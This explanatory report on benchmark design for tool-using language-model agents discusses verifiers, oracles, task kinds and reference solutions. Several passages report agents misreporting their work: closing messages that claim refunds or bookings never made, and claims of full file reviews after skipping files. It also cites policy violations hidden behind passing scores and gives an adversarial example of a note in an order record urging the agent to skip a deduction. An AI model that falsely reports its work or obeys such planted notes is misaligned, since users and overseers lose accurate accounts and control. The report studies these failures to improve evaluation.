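# Benchmark design for multi-step tool use by language-model agents

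## Tasks, environments and the problem of deciding what is correct

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks that measures how well a language model can operate other software, for example to refund an order, move a meeting or edit a file. A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to do these things. A tool is a function, with a name and a list of arguments, that a surrounding program offers to the model. In a tool call, the model writes the function's name and fills in the arguments, and the program runs the function and returns the result as text. An agent is a language model that makes tool calls in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next call, until it stops and reports to the user.

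A benchmark score depends on the combination of the model and the harness, the program that runs the loop. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models under five harnesses on the same tasks in *MultiVerse*, a benchmark that simulates 35 services such as Gmail and Stripe. On tasks where the agent had to ask the user for missing information, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.3 percentage points higher under the OpenHands harness than under a bare loop, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10.7 points lower.

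The environment is the system the tools act on, such as a shop's database or a file system. Its state is everything it stores at a given moment. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, keeps the state in a database that the agent can read and change only through tools. Seven of the 15 retail tools write to the database. A trajectory is the ordered record of one run: the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Trajectories can be long, and in the worked solutions that Yang and colleagues store, one for each task, the median is 17 tool calls.

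*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task as a user's query, an initial state, a set of available tools and an expected outcome. Because many tasks have more than one acceptable outcome, it is more useful to replace the expected outcome with a verifier, the part of the benchmark that examines a finished run and returns pass or fail.

For example, a customer of an online shop asks to return everything in order O-17, which contains opened headphones at 60 dollars, a final-sale shirt at 25 dollars and an unopened cable at 15 dollars. Under the shop's policy, opened items lose 10% of their price on return, and the shop does not take back final-sale items. The customer keeps the shirt and gets 60 − 6 = 54 dollars for the headphones and 15 dollars for the cable, so the correct refund is 69 dollars. The initial state is the shop's database before the return. The agent might have tools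 to look up an order, look up the policy and issue a return. The verifier has to check that the final database shows a 69-dollar refund for the headphones and cable, and that nothing else has changed.

### The test-oracle problem

The author of a verifier needs a way to know which result is correct. Software testers faced this problem long before language models. A test runs a program on an input, and something must then decide whether the output is correct. Testers call the procedure that decides this a test oracle, a term that goes back to William Howden in 1978. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" when no oracle exists for them, or when working out the correct output is too hard in practice. The difficulty of obtaining a reliable oracle is called the test-oracle problem.

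Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, a tester can call that correct only by knowing from some other source that century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400. Such a source is easy to find for leap years but hard to find for most real programs. Mughal and Bilal recommend that testers ask what evidence they could cite to defend an oracle's verdict. For O-17, they could cite the written policy and the item records, from which anyone can redo the sum. If the policy left open whether the 10% applied to the opened item or to the whole refund, nobody could defend 69 against 67.50, however carefully the verifier was coded.

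*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the ways testers decide whether a program's output is correct, and describes four main kinds. Testers can take an oracle from a specification or derive one from another source, such as an earlier version of the program. They can also rely on implicit oracles, such as the rule that a crash is a fault whatever the program is for. If none of these is available, a person judges the output. Implicit oracles are of little use in agent benchmarks, because a failed run often ends with a polite message rather than a crash. Benchmark designers instead store a reference solution, check properties that every correct outcome must have, or execute the run again independently.

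Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a benchmark in software-testing terms, with tasks as test cases, the agent as the system under test, and the reward function as the oracle. Chen objects that benchmark users treat the reward function as the definition of success, so every run relies on it and nobody tests it. The oracle might catch a fault in an ordinary program, but its own faults go undetected.

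### Why agents make the problem harder

Many different trajectories can complete the same task. On O-17, the agent can read the policy before or after the order, and it can return the two items together or one at a time. *EnvFactory* (2026), a method for generating practice environments for agents, similarly notes that independent read-only calls can come in any order and that an argument such as the maximum number of search results can vary harmlessly. *AgentLens* (2026) concludes that one reference trajectory cannot represent all the correct strategies for a task, and merges several passing trajectories into a tree of known-good routes.

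Yao and colleagues used a simpler method. They ignored the steps the agent took, compared the final database with a target database, and wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final database could be correct. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives similar advice. The company's engineers found that tests that required an exact sequence of tool calls were brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

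The advice has limits. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the policy, and still pass. Such violations are apparently common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) discusses work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported. In the MultiVerse settings that add instructions about how to carry out the task, Yang and colleagues found that 30.6% of failed attempts had met the outcome requirements but broken an instruction. If the agent's steps matter, the task's author has to write down the rules for them, and a final state that doesn't record those steps will not be enough to check compliance.

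Because a language model samples its output, the same agent may take a different route through the same task on each run and end in a different place. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which agents answering questions from the HotpotQA dataset produced 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. In τ-bench's original results, now of historical interest, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task eight times out of eight was about 25%. The tools were deterministic, so the variation came entirely from the models playing the agent and the customer. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that several different responses to one query may be equally acceptable,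 and a benchmark author who writes a verifier after watching one successful run has seen only one of them.

The agent's own report is not reliable evidence of success either. As Anthropic points out, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Advani examined 1,730 failed runs from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action that had not happened. Across all domains, the share ranged from 13% to 79% depending on the model family. Advani classified the messages using text patterns, which agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a 200-run sample, so the figures are approximate but unlikely to be an artefact of the method. In the telecom domain, where the simulated customer can also check the state, the share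 was only 3%. This suggests that independent checking reduces false reports, though one domain is not enough to establish the cause.

Newer models have the same fault. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as looking at a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. A verifier for O-17 therefore has to check the database for the refund. The closing message needs a separate check, because it has to tell the customer what they need to know, such as why the shirt is not coming back.

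### Wrong verdicts and invalid tasks

False acceptance means that a verifier passes wrong work, and false rejection means that it fails correct work. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the older names from decision theory, the miss and the false alarm. Barr and colleagues give exact definitions, which carry over directly. Write V(r) for "the verifier passes run r" and G(r) for "run r is really correct". Then:

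- the verifier is sound if V(r) ⇒ G(r) for every run, which rules out false acceptance;
- the verifier is complete if G(r) ⇒ V(r) for every run, which rules out false rejection.

Barr and colleagues treat the ground truth, G, as an imaginary oracle that is always right, and add that a real oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete. For a benchmark task, G is the outcome, or set of outcomes, that counts as correct.

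O-17 shows how reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. A verifier that only checks for some refund on the order passes an agent that refunded 75 dollars (no deduction), 67.50 (10% off both items) or 94 (the shirt included). Requiring a single refund record of 69 dollars rules out those amounts, but it also fails an agent that refunded 54 and 15 dollars separately, which the policy does not forbid. Checking the sum of the refunds instead fixes that case, but would pass an agent that refunded 69 dollars for the wrong items.

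Rejecting correct answers can badly distort a score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing research results, and 95% after repairs. One fault was a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. The repairs also included fixing ambiguous task descriptions and using a less restrictive harness, so the grader accounts for only part of the 53-point gain.

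Even with a sound and complete verifier, a task may measure the wrong thing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) separate these two problems in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity means that a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the capability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates success. They applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found seven with faults in task validity and seven with faults in outcome validity.

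The "if and only if" condition can fail in two ways. A task is impossible if even a capable agent cannot solve it, perhaps because a tool is broken or the request omits a detail the agent cannot find, and this makes the score too low. A task has a shortcut if an incapable agent can solve it, which makes the score too high. The best-known shortcut is in τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, and so beats a GPT-4o agent that scored 35% on the airline set. They class this as both a failure of task validity and a breach of their outcome checks. Both classifications seem fair, since the task's designer could either change the request so that some action is necessary or have the verifier also require a correct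 explanation to the customer.

### Five kinds of task

To cover ordinary delegated work, a suite needs at least five kinds of task. A simple task needs one operation. A compound task combines several operations in one request, all of them possible. A partial task is one where only part of the request is possible or allowed. An adversarial task contains something, in the request or in the tool output, that pushes the agent towards a wrong action. A cross-system task needs changes in two or more systems, which must be consistent with each other afterwards.

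This division is not standard, and published suites use others. Yang and colleagues use four settings, based on whether a task adds instructions about the agent's behaviour and whether the agent must ask the user for something. *TIER* (2026) introduces DepthBench, which contains single-call queries, queries to which the tools are irrelevant, and compositions of depth two to six. *SciAgentGym* (2026) sorts 259 science tasks only by length, into bands of up to three steps, four to seven, and eight or more. A three-step task would therefore fall in SciAgentGym's shortest band but among DepthBench's multi-call compositions, so scores on "multi-step" tasks are not comparable between the two.

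For the person writing the verifier, the kind of outcome that counts as correct matters more than the length of the task. Four of the five requests below lead to the same 69 dollars, but the verifier has to check something different each time.

| Kind | Request about O-17 | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Return the cable. | A refund of 15 dollars |
| Compound | Return the headphones and the cable. | Refunds of 54 + 15 = 69 dollars |
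| Partial | Return everything. | 69 dollars; the shirt stays, and the customer learns why |
| Adversarial | Return the headphones and the cable. A note in the order record tells the agent to skip the 10% deduction. | 69 dollars, despite the note |
| Cross-system | Return the headphones and the cable, and update the payment service and the stock list. | 69 dollars in both the order database and the payment service; both items in the stock list as returns |

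## Simple and compound tasks

In its basic form, a simple task gives the agent everything it needs for one tool call. If a customer writes "return item 3 of order O-17", the agent has to choose the return tool rather than the cancellation tool and fill in the item and order numbers. In a variant, no tool fits the request. If the customer asks the shop's agent for tomorrow's weather, the agent should abstain, which means making no call. Failures on simple tasks are easy to diagnose because the agent can only have picked the wrong tool, filled in a wrong argument, or misjudged whether to make a call.

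### The Berkeley leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) presents the best-known collection of simple tasks. For most of its single-turn questions, the scorer parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares this with a reference call instead of running the function. Differences in formatting therefore do not affect the score.

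*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested small open models on four of these categories and on NESTful, a separate benchmark in which later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed.

| Category | What the model must do | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B |
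|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Fill in one call | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| Multiple | Choose one function from several and call it once | 96.0 | 87.0 |
| Parallel | Call one function several times, independently | 91.5 | 2.5 |
| Parallel-multiple | Make several independent calls to a choice of functions | 89.5 | 5.5 |
| NESTful | Use one call's result as an argument of a later call | 34.5 | 6.3 |

Even small models do well on simple questions, so these no longer help to rank strong models. A suite should still include them as a baseline because they help to explain failures on harder tasks. For example, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B fills in a single call well but scores only 6.3% on compound tasks, and compound tasks alone would not have explained that score. The standard release of the same model scores 87.5% on parallel calls, so the fault lies in the fine-tuning rather than the model's size. Qwen3-8B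 has a different problem. On NESTful it scored 0.979 out of 1 for naming the right functions but only 0.774 for the right arguments, which suggests that it can choose the right tools but has trouble passing values between them.

A baseline on simple tasks can reveal damage that a compound score hides. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that lost 57 percentage points on BFCL's expert-curated single-turn questions while its multi-turn score rose from 21.9% to 26.0%. Its abstention score also rose, from 88.8% to 95.8%. A model that made fewer calls overall would show that improvement too, so abstention scores are hard to interpret unless the suite also includes similar requests that require a call.

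Abstaining from a tool call is hardest when a tool looks relevant. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a model given the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" called a function named lawsuit_search. It made unnecessary calls on 17 of BFCL's 240 curated abstention questions, compared with 11 and 6 for two other models. In every case, the function's name or parameters overlapped with the request. Asking a shop's agent about the weather is therefore a weak test of abstention. A better test is to request an exchange when the agent's only tool issues refunds.

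The current version, BFCL V4, has 5,106 questions, according to *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for the EvalScope testing toolkit. Web search and memory tasks make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations 30%. Curated single-turn questions, user-contributed ones and abstention account for 10% each. A model that never called a tool would therefore score all 10 points for abstention, so the category scores are a better baseline than the total.

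V4's multi-turn scores need particular care. They cover 800 conversations in four equal groups: a base group, one with long contexts, one that withholds a function, and one that withholds a value. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, ran eight models on all 800. GPT-5.4 came fourth with 34.0%, behind open models with 27 and 9 billion parameters. Much of this result seems to come from the scoring. The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, and the scorer fails the whole conversation if the model makes no call on a turn where the reference solution has one. When Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking, its score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points on the three sets of conversations they report. *Forethought* (2026) reports that the standard scorer also rejects some runs that reach the right state by another route.

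### Compound tasks as graphs

Popescu and colleagues give a definition that separates a compound task from a batch of simple ones. Draw each necessary call as a point, c₁, c₂ and so on, and draw an arrow from cᵢ to cⱼ if cⱼ needs the result of cᵢ. Because no call can wait for its own result, the arrows never form a loop, and the drawing is a directed acyclic graph. The arguments of a later call are then a function of the request x and the earlier results:

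aⱼ = φⱼ(x, oᵢ, …), where oᵢ is the result of call cᵢ.

In this stricter sense, a task is compound if its graph has at least one arrow. The graphs for BFCL's parallel questions have none, so an agent could make the calls in any order or all at once.

Suppose a customer asks to return the headphones and the cable from O-17 without giving any item numbers. The agent looks up the order (c₁) and the policy (c₂), then returns the headphones for 54 dollars (c₃) and the cable for 15 dollars (c₄). Both returns need the item numbers and prices from c₁ and the deduction rule from c₂, so the graph has four arrows. A designer can vary four things about such a task:

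- Length is the number of necessary calls, here four.
- Depth is the number of arrows in the longest chain, here one, because neither return depends on the other.
- Branching is how far results spread out and come together. The order lookup feeds two calls, and each return combines two results.
- Hidden information is whatever the solution needs and the request leaves out, here the item numbers, the prices and the 10% rule.

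The number of calls in a task and the depth of the dependencies between them make it harder in different ways. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) held the length at ten calls and varied the depth. GPT-5 succeeded on nearly 90% of tasks at depth one and on fewer than 30% at depths of four to eight. Its success rate rose slightly at the greatest depths, where the dependency graph becomes a single chain. If a benchmark reported only the number of steps, all of these tasks would appear equally hard.

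### How errors compound

If an agent gets each call right with probability p, and a task needs n calls that must all be right, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. At 95% per call, the agent completes a ten-call task about 60% of the time and a twenty-call task about 36% of the time. At 99% per call, it completes the ten-call task about 90% of the time. Small differences on simple tasks can therefore become large differences on compound ones.

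The formula assumes that calls are independent, that they are equally hard, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true. A wrong value early on can cause later calls to fail, so errors cluster. An agent that notices an odd result can go back and fix the mistake. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If an agent is 100% reliable per call on half the tasks and 90% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but it completes about 67% of the ten-call tasks rather than the 60% given by the formula.

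The results of Maekawa and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula pⁿ. GPT-5 completed 72.5% of tasks that needed five calls, 38.2% of those that needed ten and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. Under the formula, doubling the number of calls should square the success rate. Squaring the five-call rate predicts 52.6% for ten calls, well above the actual 38.2%. Squaring the ten-call rate predicts 14.6% for twenty calls, very close to the actual 15.0%, though this match may be partly luck, since the longer tasks were also deeper on average. The formula is still useful for diagnosis. If an agent's compound score is far below what its simple score predicts, the agent probably has trouble with composition itself, such as losing track of values.

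### Four ways to generate compound tasks

An author who writes the request first has to work out the correct solution afterwards, and may get it wrong. The four generators below build the solution before the request or along with it, so the ground truth comes from how the task is built. One starts from known faults, one from an abstract graph, one from a filled database and one from a sequence of tools.

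Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) combine small problems to build tasks for the telecom part of τ²-bench, where a simulated customer has a phone that does not work. Each problem has three sets of functions. Initialization functions create the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode. Solution functions fix it, and assertion functions check the final state, for example that the phone has service. The generator groups alternative or mutually exclusive problems, picks at most one from each group, and joins the functions of the chosen problems. It then runs the solution and confirms that all the assertions hold, and that the task stays unsolved until the last fix.

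This produced 2,285 tasks from 15 groups. Barres and colleagues kept 114 of the tasks, with two to nine problems each. In 2025, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions, and the best of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 49% of the telecom tasks. Some models have since done much better on a corrected version. *A Matter of TASTE* reports that Gemini 3 Flash completed 90% or 94%, depending on which model played the customer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81%, but GPT-5.2 completed only 55% or 62%. A weakness of the design is that joining separate faults mainly makes a task longer, although the domain adds some depth because a phone often needs basic service before its mobile data can work.

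Maekawa and colleagues generate the graph first, so they can set its depth directly. Their generator, FuncBenchGen, takes the number of necessary functions, the depth, and the number of irrelevant functions. It builds a chain of the chosen depth, then attaches the remaining necessary functions to it. Some irrelevant functions accept values from the necessary ones, and others are unconnected to them. Each function gets a random name, such as func_yep, and each variable a random three-digit value. The agent sees the functions' descriptions and the starting values, but not the graph, and must compute one target value using at most twice the minimum number of calls. A function that receives a wrong input returns a random wrong number and no error message.

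Because the generator makes new tasks for each test, the suite has no fixed size and no model can have seen the answers in training. GPT-5 was the best of seven models by a wide margin. GPT-4.1 completed 12.0% of the five-call tasks and 0.2% of the twenty-call ones. Irrelevant functions hurt performance most when they were compatible with the necessary ones. GPT-5 never called a function that did not exist, but 79.6% of its faulty calls used a value it had not yet obtained, and the rest used a wrong value. When each result also repeated all the values found so far, GPT-5's success on five-call tasks with compatible distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, which suggests that much of the difficulty was keeping track of earlier values. Newer models would probably score higher. The tasks are artificial, since real function names carry meaning and real tools often report errors. None of the tasks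 involves changing a stored state.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts with data for three simulated Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. A language model first fills a database for each product in order of dependency, adding artists before their albums and albums before their songs. The database rejects any record that refers to something missing, and scripts then correct inconsistent dates and counts. The three databases hold 76,317 rows, and each serves about a hundred tasks. Building the data separately from the tasks matters because an environment built for a single task may contain little besides the answer.

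In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.7 explores a copy of the database, makes a change and then writes a request for it. The difference between the database before and after the change is the ground truth. Two deliberate gaps make the task harder for the agent under test. The first is an information gap. The request gives a rule rather than the values, such as "add the unavailable songs in my favorites", so the agent has to find every such song. The second is a tool gap. Opus 4.7 can query the database directly and run code, while the agent has only the product's ordinary tools. Three models with the same tools as Opus 4.7 then attempt each task, and Zheng and colleagues keep it if at least two reproduce the recorded change. They also remove tasks that a weak model solves easily.

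The resulting 323 tasks change 24.9 rows on average. Of eleven models from mid-2026, Kimi K3 had the highest average success rate, at 73.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 72.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 68.8%. No model succeeded in all three attempts on more than 60% of the tasks. In one run, Tencent's Hy3 starred a friendship in the wrong direction while tidying a player's friend list. It later set the correct field but did not clear the wrong one, so it failed the task after 46 tool calls with seven of eight checks satisfied.

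Giving the agents code execution closes most of the tool gap but does not close the information gap. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose to 81.1%, and the average number of tool calls across all models fell from 60 to 16. The gains were largest on tasks that involve filtering many records and smallest on those that depend on an exact threshold. A task's length in calls therefore depends partly on the tools available.

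E-Bench's three validating models, however, had privileged access, so their agreement shows that the recorded change fits the request, but not that an agent with ordinary tools can find the information needed to make it. The best model solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, so most of them can be solved with ordinary tools. Outsiders cannot check the rest because Zheng and colleagues keep the tasks and environments private to prevent training on them.

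TASTE, the method in *A Matter of TASTE*, starts from the sequence of tools. Its designers argue that people who write scenarios first keep returning to the same few combinations. TASTE samples each tool from a model that looks at the previous two. This model keeps separate counts for sequences that a language model judged plausible and implausible, and favours tools according to

P(next tool) ∝ (S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ)^T,

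where S⁺ and S⁻ are the tool's smoothed frequencies after the same two tools in plausible and implausible sequences. λ sets how strongly bad examples count, and T controls how sharply the sampler prefers the best candidates. For example, changing a reservation straight after cancelling it soon becomes unlikely. Training raised the share of plausible sequences from 6.7%, for tools picked at random, to 86.7%.

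The method then samples 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and takes a representative from each group. A language model writes a customer's request and database records to fit each chosen sequence. Next, an agent tries to solve the task with shuffled and incomplete hints from the solution, which tests whether the task is solvable with ordinary tools. Finally, the method rewrites the task to make it more confusing.

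The resulting benchmark, τ^c-Bench, has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, the same numbers as the τ²-bench sets it extends. It cost $725 to generate. The share of short tool sequences that are unique, a measure of variety in tool combinations, is up to 111% higher than in τ²-bench. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 82% on τ²-bench to 56% on τ^c-Bench for airline tasks, and from 94% to 61% for telecom tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash as the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell less, from 72% to 64% for airline tasks and from 81% to 72% for telecom tasks.

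The drop may come mostly from the confusing rewrites rather than the new sequences. In a separate comparison on airline and retail tasks, the rewrites alone cut success by 36 to 55%. The tasks seem sound, since the researchers examined all 15 that no agent solved and found them all valid. But TASTE records only tool names, not which results feed which arguments, so a varied seven-tool sequence can still be shallow.

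### When a compound task is simple in practice

A task with a deep graph may still be easy if the agent can skip some of the calls. For example, a request may already contain the answer to a lookup. If the customer says "return item 3, the 15-dollar cable", the agent doesn't need the order record, and the arrow from c₁ to c₄ disappears. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by rewriting requests so that values from the database appear only as rules. They keep what a real user would know, such as a playlist's name.

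Guessable arguments have the same effect. If a task depends on five lookups and the agent does each correctly 80% of the time, it should complete 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of such tasks. If each result has only two equally likely values, guessing corrects half of the failed lookups, which raises the success rate per lookup to 90% and the completion rate to 59%. Easily guessed arguments include sequential item numbers, a customer's only payment card, and facts that the model learned in training, such as an airport's code. In a BFCL conversation that Liu and Han describe, the user does not say which stock to buy, and a model can guess the one that appears most often in the answer keys. The scorer skips that turn, so guessing there does not lower the score.

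FuncBenchGen's random values are the strongest protection against guessing, since a guess at a three-digit number succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. In a realistic environment, a designer can use random identifiers and add records that differ from the right one only in a detail the agent has to look up. Barres and colleagues check that a task stays unsolved until the last fix, which catches unnecessary actions but not unnecessary lookups. A designer can find unnecessary lookups by removing one lookup tool at a time and rerunning the agent. If the agent still succeeds about as often, the lookup was not needed and the task is shallower than its graph shows.

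## Reference solutions and reference implementations

Benchmark authors most often establish a task's ground truth by writing a reference solution, a stored sequence of tool calls known to complete the task, and running it from the task's initial state. The verifier then compares the resulting state with the agent's final state. This is less error-prone than writing the target state by hand, because the environment computes the effects of each call, such as an order's new status. A successful run also proves that the task can be completed.

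### Comparing final states

Let s₀ be the initial state, a* the reference solution and a the agent's actions. Write T(s₀, a) for the state after running a from s₀. A verifier that required T(s₀, a) = T(s₀, a*) would fail almost every correct run, because the two runs happen at different times and the environment may give new records different identifiers. The verifier therefore applies a projection ρ, a function that drops or normalises whatever may legitimately differ. It passes the run if and only if

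ρ(T(s₀, a)) = ρ(T(s₀, a*)).

Suppose a customer asks to return the headphones and the cable from O-17. The reference solution and a correct agent might leave these refund records:

| Run | Refund ID | Item | Amount | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | R-501 | Headphones | 54 | 09:00 |
| Reference | R-502 | Cable | 15 | 09:00 |
| Agent | R-731 | Cable | 15 | 14:12 |
| Agent | R-732 | Headphones | 54 | 14:13 |

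If ρ drops the identifiers and times and ignores the order of the rows, both runs leave the same two records, (headphones, 54) and (cable, 15). The agent passes if the rest of the database also matches.

The choice of ρ now determines the trade-off between false rejection and false acceptance. Here ρ should convert the refund records into an amount per item, since keeping every record unchanged would drop too little and keeping only the total would drop too much. The right choice also depends on the task. A "last modified" time rarely matters, but a meeting's start time may be central to the request. Because other records refer to identifiers, ρ should renumber the refunds in a fixed order, for example by item, and update the references to match. If it deleted the identifiers, the verifier could miss a payment attached to the wrong refund.

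A request such as "book any free room" has several correct final states, so the benchmark author has to store several references or check properties of the final state instead.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) compares changes instead of whole states. Its 224 tasks run on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The verifier copies every table before and after the run and sorts the differences into added rows, deleted rows, and rows that kept their key but changed their contents. Each task has a contract that lists the required changes, and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other change sets the task's score to zero. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document from Box and tag the correctly filed one. The contract requires one deletion and one update, so an agent that also deleted an unrelated file would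 score zero.

Language models wrote most of these contracts together with the requests, and people reviewed them. None of the contracts come from running a solution. A contract can be more flexible than a stored state, since it can require only that a field contain a certain phrase. But it does not prove that the task is solvable, so the reviewers had to check that separately.

Pysklo and colleagues criticise τ-bench for checking only the target state and missing unwanted changes elsewhere. That objection applies to a verifier that checks only selected rows, but comparing two complete databases catches any unwanted change unless ρ has dropped it.

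### Matching the calls

A verifier can also compare the agent's calls with the reference calls. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools. Its exact-match score checks whether the agent used exactly the reference tools, by name. A second score gives the share of reference tools the agent used, and a third checks the arguments. A language model also compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. He and colleagues removed tools with duplicate functions, such as a second flight search, because an agent that chose the duplicate would otherwise fail. Removing duplicates may not be possible in a suite built on a real company's tools.

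Exact match can be lower or higher than answer accuracy. On indirectly worded requests, GPT-5 mini matched the reference tools 15.5% of the time but gave the correct answer 38.0% of the time, so at least 22.5% of its runs reached an accepted answer by a route that exact match rejects. In another setting, Claude 4 matched the reference tools on 46.3% of requests but answered only 41.8% correctly, so at least 4.5% of its runs used the right tools and still got the answer wrong. The strictness of exact match explains only part of the gap in GPT-5 mini's scores. He et al. point out that a model can call the wrong tools and then answer from memory, which a check on the answer alone would miss.

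*C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allows for different orders of tool calls by listing all the valid ones. People first record which tools depend on the results of others. An algorithm then generates every order that respects these dependencies, including orders with simultaneous calls, and arranges them as a tree of paths. In the paper's example, an agent preparing a slide show about popular films has to create a presentation, look up a ranking, get details of the ranked films, and then make the slides. The details depend on the ranking, and the slides depend on both the details and the presentation, which leaves five possible paths. Each call the agent makes rules out the paths it doesn't match, and the run fails if none remain.

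For the return of the headphones and cable, both lookups have to come before both returns. The lookups can happen in either order or together, which makes three possibilities, and so can the returns, so the tree has 3 × 3 = 9 paths. The number of paths grows quickly with the number of independent calls, reaching 541 for five. A more serious limit is that every path contains the same calls, so the tree doesn't allow for a solution that uses different ones.

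The next table shows how five runs on this task would be graded under each of the three approaches, assuming that the path tree compares arguments as well as names and that ρ lists refunds item by item.

| Run | Correct? | Tool names | Path tree | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also looks up the customer's earlier orders | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Returns both items in one call | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
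| Refunds 60 dollars for the headphones | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Makes the right calls, but the cable's return times out | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Never reads the policy and guesses the 10% deduction | By luck | Fail | Fail | Pass |

State comparison is therefore the better default for tasks that change something. Call matching is more useful when a task only reads data, or when the benchmark's author wants to know where a run went wrong. Yu and colleagues use the tree to measure how far an agent got before its first mismatch and to check whether it took a shortest path. Claude 3.7 solved 39% of their multi-tool tasks but never took a shortest path, which comparing final states would not have shown. It presumably missed the shortest paths because it made its calls one at a time.

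### Programs that compute the answer

A stored solution fits only one task. A reference implementation is a trusted program that computes the correct result for any input of a given kind. For returns like O-17, it could be a single formula:

refund = Σ price × (0.9 if the item is opened, otherwise 1), summed over the requested items that are not final-sale.

The author can use this program to generate a new order for each test. If the headphones cost 80 dollars, the refund is 72 + 15 = 87 dollars, and a model that memorised the answer 69 fails.

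The program also helps detect drift, a gradual mismatch between a benchmark's stored answers and its environment. If the shop raises its deduction to 15%, a program that reads the rate from the policy will return 51 + 15 = 66 dollars, and the difference from the stored 69 alerts the author. Drift is a constant problem on live services, and Pysklo and colleagues note that benchmarks there have to fetch the ground truth at run time.

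A reference program has to settle every question that the policy leaves open, and its choices become part of the ground truth. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, give an example from RuleArena, a benchmark that tests how well models apply real rules. In one task, the model must calculate the cost of a flight with several bags. The rules grant a free allowance for some of the bags but don't specify which ones. The reference program applies the allowance to the bags where it saves the most, for a total of $949. Another allocation gives $1,019, and a model that chose it could fail without breaking any stated rule.

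### When the reference is wrong

Xiao and Cai's November 2026 audit covers nine public benchmarks in which models apply a written policy to a case. In RuleArena's tax tasks, the taxpayer must subtract one line of the form from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The reference program leaves out the second step. In one case, it carries forward 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090 dollars and computes a refund of 387 dollars. If it had entered zero, the taxpayer would owe 703 dollars.

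The missing step affected 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai corrected them and rescored the same responses from three models. GPT-6 Luna rose from 241 accepted answers to 261, Claude Haiku 5.5 from 209 to 224, and Gemma 4 31B from 195 to 220. Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to 4. A single fault in a reference implementation can therefore produce wrong reference answers for many tasks, and fixing that fault corrects them all.

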